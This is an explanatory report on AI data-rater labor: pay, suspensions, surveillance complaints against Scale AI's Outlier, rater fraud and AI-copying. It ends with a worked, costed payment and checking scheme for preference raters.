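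Rates can also drop between projects. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of contractors $21 an hour and offered them similar work at $16, according to news reports. A contractor can turn down such an offer, but may then have to take another vendor's unpaid tests.

Vendors dispute the claim that they underpay. Fairwork, a research project that scores digital labor platforms, assessed four of the vendors on Silva's list and found that only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Appen replied that it had since introduced rates at or above the local minimum. Scale AI called parts of the evaluation subjective and said it had safeguards to keep earnings at or above the minimum.

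### What 160 data workers said about their jobs

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The sample also included writers and content moderators. Most respondents were employees rather than contractors, whose share the report gives as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The percentages can't be taken as estimates for the whole industry, but the workers' accounts are detailed enough to show how particular rules affect the work.

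Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Like Yupp's random rewards, unclear standards weaken the incentive to do better. Vendors need to hide which items are tests, but they can still explain the standard.

Some of the standards look dubious. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the answers they saw. On OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If GlobalLogic's questions were similarly open to disagreement, an honest rater could not have reached 97%.

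A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer who lacked that expertise had marked their answers down. Managers discouraged an appeal and suggested doing more tasks to raise the average. That advice makes sense for a worker who wants to keep the job, but it leaves the developer with a correct expert label recorded as an error and gives the expert a reason to work faster.

Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the limit. If the skipped tasks are the long ones, the developer will get few labels on the hard cases.

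Time pressure can also lead raters to use AI openly. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said in an interview quoted in the report that managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour researching it themselves. A vendor that gives this instruction can hardly treat AI use as cheating, but the developer may believe it is paying for independent human checking.

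Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified guideline violation. Support sent what looked like a template email, and the worker got back in only because a friendly manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them by mistake. Platforms say, as Stack Overflow did, that explaining their decisions would help people cheat.

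### Contractor status and the lawsuits

Mercor recommends classifying most raters as independent contractors because nobody can predict how long a project will last. In the United States, contractors have no right to the minimum wage or overtime, but the company has to let them decide when and how they work. A five-minute timer and compulsory methods are hard to reconcile with that freedom, so the classification is now being disputed in court.

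Workers have filed several US lawsuits against Scale AI. In court documents seen by Agence France-Presse, they accuse the company of failing to pay people, treating employees as contractors and exposing workers to traumatic material without enough protection. According to Dawn, Scale declined to comment on the cases but said it makes its pay bands clear, matches or exceeds local minimum wages, warns people before they see sensitive content and lets them stop a task at any time.

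If courts ruled that these workers were employees, vendors would probably have to pay for more of the time they spend waiting and training. Signing up far more raters than a project needs would then become expensive, and vendors would have more reason to keep the raters they had trained.

Okinyi and Oyange (2026) describe content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria whose employers never gave them their employment contracts and confidentiality agreements, so they couldn't check what they had agreed to. The moderators used European data protection law to obtain the documents.

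### Monitoring software and the complaints against Scale AI

A company that pays by the hour wants evidence that somebody was working. The simplest tools, such as Hubstaff (which Mercor mentions), track time spent on a job. Session-replay tools log what appears on a web page, each movement of the cursor and often what the user types, and can play the log back like a video.

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, which noyb says has more than 900,000 freelance workers. It sent two to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb argues that Outlier's surveillance violates workers' right to data protection.

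In the complaints, noyb says that Outlier ran advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, made workers repeatedly verify their identity through a company called Persona, and did not answer their requests for their personal data (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*).

A Dutch worker recorded their browser's traffic on May 22, 2026, and found connections to trackers linked to LinkedIn, Google, the session-replay company Fullstory and others, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input. Reuters counted up to 19 trackers in the complaints it saw, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which also reports that the Paris research group DiPLab could rebuild a whole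 work session as a video from the recorded file.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, asks for consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson said a separate program, which records time and screen activity on some projects, runs only if contributors opt in and switch it on themselves. As of late October, no regulator had ruled.

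A traffic record can prove that data left a worker's browser, but it can't show whether the worker consented or what the recipient did with the data, so regulators will need Scale's own records. The DiPLab research behind the complaints covers only a small part of the workforce. It drew on about 35 interviews, the browsers of 11 workers and 94 instruction manuals, according to an AI-written summary posted by Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*.

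Identity checks such as repeated face scans can reveal that someone has sold their account, but it is much less clear why preventing fraud would require trackers that send data to LinkedIn.

Even lawful monitoring is a poor measure of careful rating. A rater who reads a proof for five minutes without touching the mouse looks idle, and anyone can fake activity by moving the cursor. Close surveillance may also drive away good raters who have other options. It isn't always necessary, either. A 2024 union contract for Accenture staff who work on Google's help pages bans keystroke and mouse monitoring.

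### Spam, sold accounts and padded hours

The best-documented case of spam comes from Bulba Experts, a program Scale AI ran for Google. The program needed experts, but contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes the evidence, which comes from internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine and covering March 2023 to April 2024.

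Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because there weren't enough people to catch them, and that some who were thrown out came back by disguising their location. A former manager of one work queue said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for, and recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Supervisors resorted to blocking whole countries and running submissions through an AI-text detector, and both methods must have affected honest people too.

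Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible. The documents are good evidence that spam entered the system, and former contractors say Scale paid for some of it, but neither source shows how much spam reached Google.

Other fraud involves hiding who does the work. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so an account registered in one of them is valuable to a worker in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in these accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. The reporters posed as an account owner and advertised a 40% share of the earnings to anyone who would do the tasks. A Kenyan who replied said a Canadian owner already gave him half. On an account that pays $35 an hour, an even split would give the owner $17.50 an hour for lending the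 account.

People who buy accounts use residential proxies, which make their traffic seem to come from a home in the right country. Some sellers also cheat these buyers. The reporters paid one seller $100, but he then asked for another $50 and never handed over the account.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. This seems to have some effect, since one seller who said he ran a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

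A shared account can still produce good labels. Several of the Kenyans who answered the advertisement claimed experience in math or science, and one said that poor work got accounts suspended. But the vendor's quality score for the account now combines more than one person's work, and a developer who asked for Canadian raters to get Canadian opinions has been misled even if every label is careful.

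Suspensions may encourage workers to hold multiple accounts. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that workers in private WhatsApp groups learn to keep several accounts in case they lose one, and get tips on using AI models to do the tasks. Workers would have much less reason to keep a spare account if they could expect a quick and fair appeal.

There is less direct evidence about other kinds of gaming. Mercor treats slow work as the main weakness of hourly pay but doesn't estimate how much raters pad their hours. Padding makes labels more expensive but not worse. Raters who must explain their choices also have an obvious incentive to copy the same justification from one task to the next, a shortcut similar to the AI-written reasoning in the Bulba program.

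### How many workers use AI

The first well-known measurement of how often crowdworkers use language models to do their tasks came soon after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written summaries and recorded whether workers typed or pasted their text, and from this they estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model.

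Veselovsky and a larger team then ran a similar task on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). About 30% of workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. But summaries by workers who had been asked not to use a model contained less of the essential information.

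In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked research participants whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had.

The three figures measure different things, although they look consistent. The first two estimate AI use on one particular task, while the third is the share of people who said they had ever used AI on surveys. All three concern writing, whereas a preference rater who copies a chatbot's verdict leaves only a click, with no text for a classifier to examine. Models have improved a great deal since these studies, which makes copying more tempting and harder to notice. But paid AI trainers face more monitoring than survey participants and have more to lose. The one-third figure is therefore a reasonable warning for a vendor that takes no precautions, but a poor estimate for any particular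 rating project in 2026.

### Whether gaming harms the trained model

Paying a spammer wastes money even if a filter later removes the spam. The spam damages the model only if enough bad labels get into the training data. Landymore wonders whether the Bulba spam helps explain the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, but offers no evidence that it does.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler corrupted preference labels, trained models on them and measured how often the resulting models beat a baseline. In some cases, raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points cut the win rate by 30 points.

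That is a large effect, but it takes many careless raters to add 10 percentage points of error, because someone who clicks at random is right half the time. If honest raters are wrong on 20% of comparisons, replacing one of their labels with a random one adds only 0.3 errors on average, so a third of all labels would have to be random. A program as badly overrun as Bulba might reach that level if nobody filtered its output, but a program with one careless rater in forty would not.

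Labels copied from a good AI model are a different problem, since they may be as accurate as human ones. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one summarizer on AI preferences and another on human preferences. People preferred the first to an ordinary model 71% of the time and the second 73%. A developer whose raters secretly copy a chatbot might therefore still get a good model, but it would have paid human wages for labels it could have generated for far less.

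The copying does more harm when the developer uses people to check an AI judge. Suppose the judge is wrong on 100 comparisons out of 1,000, and careful raters would catch every mistake. If 30% of the labels secretly come from the same judge, the developer will find only about 70 of the 100 mistakes and think the judge is right 93% of the time instead of 90%.

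## A payment scheme for preference raters, worked through

Researchers who release preference datasets usually describe how they found and checked their raters, but fewer say what they paid. Their accounts show which parts of a payment scheme are already in use and which are still untested.

### How published projects hired, paid and checked raters

An early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used gold questions. A few trusted labelers at Scale AI answered many comparisons, and the comparisons several of them agreed on became test items. The project discarded the work of people who did badly on quality checks.

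Stiennon and colleagues paid trainees to label a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, trainees saw right after answering which summary the researchers had chosen and why. After training, the team drew 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool to measure agreement. Most batches also included one familiar type of comparison to show whether raters' standards were drifting. Using the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team preferred to collect more comparisons instead. The appendix on data collection doesn't give the raters' hourly wage.

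For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates on ranking answers, spotting sensitive text and responding to delicate requests. Raters they hired without a test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did (77.3% compared with 72.6%). The screening was meant to find people who notice harmful content, so this doesn't show that it failed. In an anonymous survey, 17 of the 19 raters who responded said the pay was fair, but about 40 people worked on the project and the account of the survey doesn't include the amount.

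Nvidia gives more detail about how it checked the ratings in its HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes about 200 US raters who took an English assessment and then a course ending in a test on 35 answers. At least two people reviewed every annotation. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, at least three of whom scored each answer. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 (1 would be perfect). The team had clarified its instructions and the vendor had removed raters it didn't trust, so it is unclear which change helped more. The project eventually discarded about half of all annotations. If it paid for those too, each usable annotation cost about twice what the project paid per annotation.

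Filtering can make raters look better than they are. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement of 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.843 after filtering, which kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those were far apart. The same filter would raise agreement among people who answered at random, so a payer shouldn't judge raters by the higher figure.

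*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 6,400 raters who had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words and were forbidden to use AI tools. The paper reports the two vendors' pay policies but not their rates. Scale AI sets pay by skill, project and local living costs, while Translated pays raters at least their local minimum wage and lets them formally appeal bad reviews.

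Four other projects do disclose their pay rates: *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), *PrivacyAlign* (2026) and *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026).

| Project | Raters | Hourly pay | Selection and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Hivemind* | Recruited through Prolific | $15 on average | Prescreening |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 in five countries | $28 to $90, by education and country | Training, attention tests, human audits of written explanations |
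| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 recruited through Prolific | £10 | A degree, a 99% approval rate and 200 earlier submissions |
| *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* | 3 recruited through Prolific | About $18 | A pilot that tested quality and self-consistency |

Raters usually seem to get a fixed rate, and those who do badly are removed rather than given a smaller bonus. These accounts rarely include how many raters failed the checks or whether they were still paid, which an outsider would need to know to work out what careful labels cost. Such gaps are common in machine learning. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 papers whose researchers had collected their own human labels, and about half didn't include enough information to tell whether the labelers had formal instructions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference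 data and the methods for collecting it.

### Four raters under four payment schemes

This scheme is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole, and there is little direct evidence to build on. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no RLHF research that directly examined how raters' motivation affects their labels.

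Suppose a payer buys 200 comparisons a week from each of four raters, and 20 of the 200 are gold questions. One rater is careful, one answers at random, one always picks the longer answer and one copies an AI model. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The careful rater spends two minutes on each comparison, or 6 hours 40 minutes a week. The others spend 20 seconds on each, or about 1 hour 7 minutes.
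- The piece rate is 78 cents. The other three schemes pay $18 an hour plus a bonus.
- The careless raters leave each page open for two minutes, so the payer's clock shows the same hours for everyone and all four receive $120 in base pay.
- The careful rater and the AI model each match the answer key on 95% of gold questions. The longer answer is correct on exactly ten of the 20.
- The binary bonus is $40 for at least 18 correct gold answers. The linear bonus is $4 for each correct gold answer above ten.
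- Agreement pay is $1 a point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, applied to all 200 comparisons. Careful raters and the AI model are each right on 80% of these and make independent mistakes. The better answer is equally likely to be first or second, and equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one.
- Two people who copy the same model agree 90.5% of the time.
- No bonus can be negative, and nobody loses their job during the week.

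The table shows average weekly earnings, with earnings per hour of real work in brackets:

| Rater | Piece rate | Hourly, binary bonus | Hourly, linear bonus | Agreement pay, careful partner | Agreement pay, partner using the same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $156 ($23) | $157 ($24) | $156 ($23) | $156 ($23) | $156 ($23) |
| Random | $156 ($140) | $120 ($108) | $124 ($111) | $124 ($112) | $124 ($112) |
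| Longer answer | $156 ($140) | $120 ($108) | $120 ($108) | $124 ($112) | $220 ($198) |
| Copies an AI | $156 ($140) | $157 ($141) | $156 ($140) | $156 ($140) | $201 ($181) |
| Whom the scheme fails to catch | All three careless raters | The AI copier | The AI copier | The AI copier | The AI copier and the length-picker |

The piece rate pays all four raters the same. Both gold-question bonuses identify the random rater and the one who picks the longer answer, but only because the payer balanced the gold set for length. If the longer answer were correct on 80% of gold questions, as could easily happen in an unchecked set, the rater who always picks it would earn the binary bonus about one week in five. Agreement pay is the only scheme that can pay careless raters more than careful ones, and it does so when many raters use the same shortcut.

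None of the bonuses alone makes careful work worthwhile. The careful rater works an extra 5 hours 33 minutes for about $37, or less than $7 an hour. If the payer's clock recorded only real work, careless raters would receive about $20 in base pay and gain much less by rushing. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) recommends monitoring response times, which would expose people who click quickly but not those who leave the page open.

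The prospect of losing future work is therefore a more important incentive. Suppose the payer stops giving work to anyone who gets 13 or fewer gold questions right. In any week, this catches 94% of random raters and everyone who picks by length, while a careful rater would fail by chance about once in 30,000 weeks. If the rater could earn $18 an hour elsewhere, the time saved by answering at random is worth $100, but the rater gives up the $37 bonus, so a week of cheating gains $63. A dismissed rater then loses $37 for each later week of work, because this job pays that much more than the alternative. Cheating stops paying once the rater expects about two more weeks of work.

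This calculation doesn't apply to the AI copier, who passes the gold questions and keeps both the job and the free time.

### Catching a rater who copies an AI model

Before trying to catch copiers, a payer should decide whether to allow AI help. *HelpSteer3-Preference* banned AI tools but encouraged raters to search the web. The guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) discussed language models and web search, and apparently allowed both. *PrivacyAlign* showed raters an AI-written comparison of the two answers only after they had submitted a first judgment. This gives honest raters help with long answers and lets the payer see how often the AI changes their minds, but it doesn't stop anyone from consulting another model before the first judgment.

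If the payer wants raters to judge without AI help, it can replace five of the 20 gold questions with ones that common models get wrong. To find them, it would run candidate questions through several popular models, keep those the models get wrong, and have two experts independently confirm the right answers. Some questions could depend on a rule from the training course. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* told raters to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. Someone who pasted only the answers into a chatbot would miss this rule. A copier could also paste in the whole rulebook, so these questions would mainly catch careless copiers.

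Suppose careful raters get 90% of these special questions right. Five a week is too few to judge anyone, but after four weeks the payer has 20 results and can investigate raters with 14 or fewer correct:

| Share of special questions answered correctly | Chance of an investigation each month |
|---|---|
| 20% (copying a model the payer tested) | Almost 100% |
| 60% (copying a somewhat better model) | 87% |
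| 90% (copying a model as good as careful people) | 1% |
| 90% (careful rater) | 1% |

This remedy works only while the payer can find questions that careful people answer better than the copier's model. A new model can suddenly make the whole set useless. The method also selects for experts' mistakes, because when every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. If an expert question costs $100 to make and check, and the payer retires it after 50 raters have seen it, giving each rater five questions a week costs $10 a week per rater.

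Written reasons add less than they seem to, since a rater who lets a model choose the answer can also have it write the explanation. Some style rules make human and model explanations even harder to tell apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asked raters to avoid the first person and follow a uniform format, so an honest explanation would look rather like a chatbot's. An auditor should ignore the style and check the substance, such as whether the cited error is really in the answer. This catches invented and copied reasons, and it improves the data even if it catches nobody. Ten one-minute reasons a week, with five audited for four minutes each, cost about $18 if a reviewer earns $45 an hour, and much of that money will go on confirming explanations that were fine.

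Live sessions are harder to fake. Once a month, the rater could share a screen for 20 minutes and talk a reviewer through about ten new comparisons. At the same wages, this would cost $21 a month, or about $5 a week. It would reveal someone who couldn't do the work without the AI, and perhaps someone who had rented the account. It would miss a skilled rater who works properly during the session and copies for the rest of the month. Comparing accuracy in the session with the rater's usual accuracy wouldn't help, because on ten questions the score of a rater who is normally right 80% of the time typically varies by 13 points.

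The payer could use both the special questions and Zhang and colleagues' conditional agreement score to choose whom to interview. An honest rater with unusual opinions may look suspicious on either measure, so the payer should dismiss a rater only after a failed interview or clear evidence of copying. These methods won't reliably catch a skilled rater who copies a model that does as well as careful people even on the special questions. If models are that good, the payer should consider whether it still needs those human labels, or needs people only for taste and for independent checks of the AI.

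### Training and the size of the bonus

The payer should pay raters for training, since it chooses what the training covers and benefits from it. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest practice on deliberately tricky items, with feedback after each one, until the trainee has rated at least ten adequately. Two hours of training at $18 an hour cost $36. If a third of trainees fail, training costs $54 for each person who goes on to work, or about $5 a week if they stay for ten weeks.

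Some people will take the course only for the money, particularly if they can sign up again under another name. The payer could limit the loss with one identity check and an unpaid quiz of a few minutes before the course. A much longer unpaid test would save more money, but it would put off good raters who have other work.

The bonus should be linear, at $4 for each correct gold answer above ten. With the five special questions included, a careful rater averages 18.75 correct answers and a $35 bonus. This is large enough to notice and still leaves more than three quarters of the pay guaranteed. The $40 binary bonus pays about the same on average, but a careful rater would miss all of it roughly one week in eight.

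A good argument for the binary version is that it pays much less to people who copy a model's answers. Someone copying a model that gets only one of the five special questions right would win the $40 about 3% of the time, whereas the linear bonus would still pay them $21 on average. But the monthly investigation is meant to deal with copying, and using the bonus for that too would make honest raters' income less predictable.

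Without the threat of dismissal, the bonus would have to be about $100 a week to make careful rating worthwhile. To keep total pay the same, the payer would have to cut base pay to about $8.50 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in many places. Raters' pay would also be exposed to mistakes in the answer key.

### When raters can't decide

InstructGPT's raters could mark ties and skip unclear requests. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instead made raters choose unless both answers were terrible, so that they would look harder for small differences. This seems to have partly worked. When two answers had received the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined choices still favored one of them 45.5% of the time. But 22% of all comparisons averaged out to no preference and were useless for training.

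The example scheme therefore has a "slightly better" option for close calls and an "unsure" option for raters who lack the knowledge to judge. On a gold question, "unsure" counts as half a correct answer, the average score for a guess. Someone who always chose it would score ten and get no bonus. If an honest rater uses it on nine ordinary comparisons a week, the payer spends about $5 on time that produces no label but learns which items to send to a specialist.

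The main risk is that raters will choose "unsure" on long items they could judge with more work. The payer can compare how often each rater chooses it with how often others do on similar items, and ask about large differences. The payer shouldn't set a strict quota, because raters who had used theirs up would have to guess.

### Paying for successful appeals

When an answer key is wrong, every careful rater loses $4 and learns to give an answer they know is wrong. So the payer should pay raters for the time they spend on appeals they win. If the rater and a second reviewer each spend ten minutes on an appeal, it costs $10.50, or about $5 a week if one appeal succeeds every two weeks.

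An appeal reveals that a question is a gold question, so the payer would have to retire it, which is expensive for the special ones. If the payer retires a $100 question after ten uses instead of 50, the cost per use rises from $2 to $10. The extra cost is probably worth it, because several appeals against the same question are a good sign that the answer key is wrong.

### Separate rules for facts and taste

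The gold bonus should apply only to comparisons with a checkable answer. For comparisons that depend on taste, the payer should offer the same hourly wage and no bonus for accuracy or agreement. The payer should ask many people when public opinion on a question matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* collected judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, which lets developers see how opinion divides. Ten judgments at 78 cents each cost $7.80, so a payer would reserve this approach for a few hundred important questions.

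Without a bonus, raters may rush the taste questions. Mixing them with factual ones in the same session would help a little, but raters can usually tell the two kinds apart. The payer could audit whether the written reasons refer to what the answers contain, without judging the preference. Taste questions would still be less protected against rushing than factual ones, but the available ways of tying pay to "correct" taste would discourage honest minority opinions.

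Many comparisons involve both accuracy and preference. One answer about a medicine may be more accurate and the other kinder. The payer can ask separately which answer has fewer errors and which the rater would rather receive, and pay the bonus only on the factual question. Asking both questions takes longer, so it makes sense only when the difference between accuracy and preference matters for training.

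### Continued work for reliable raters

Reliable raters should have first claim on new work, so that they have something to lose. Lambert describes a typical small data contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000, and says the early data is more likely to be discarded. Teams hope to improve their models most in the later weeks, but by then raters who expect the job to end have little reason to fear dismissal. A vendor could reduce this problem by promising good raters a place on the next project and paying them half their base pay when it has no work. If one week in ten is idle, the guarantee costs about $6 a week.

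A stable group may also teach the model its own habits and opinions. *PrivacyAlign* avoided this by limiting each person to six samples. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters whose ratings they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The small gap is reassuring, but the same team had hired and trained both sets of raters. A payer could keep a stable group for factual work and regularly recruit new people for questions of taste.

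### What the whole scheme costs

| Component | Weekly cost per rater |
|---|---|
| Base pay | $120 |
| Accuracy bonus | $35 |
| Paid training | $5 |
| Gold questions that models get wrong | $10 |
| Written reasons and audits | $18 |
| Live sessions | $5 |
| Appeals | $5 |
| Guarantee for idle weeks | $6 |
| Total | $204 |

A careful rater supplies 171 usable labels a week, not counting gold questions and "unsure" answers, at about $1.19 each. That figure excludes the vendor's fee, the ordinary gold questions and any extra judgments on matters of taste. An unchecked piece rate costs 78 cents a label. Assuming the scheme removed every careless rater, it would cost less per careful label only if more than about a third of the unchecked labels were worthless.

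A payer with mostly honest raters could therefore save money by dropping the written reasons or checking experienced raters less often. It should be more reluctant to drop checks for shortcuts that raters share, because the resulting errors don't average out.
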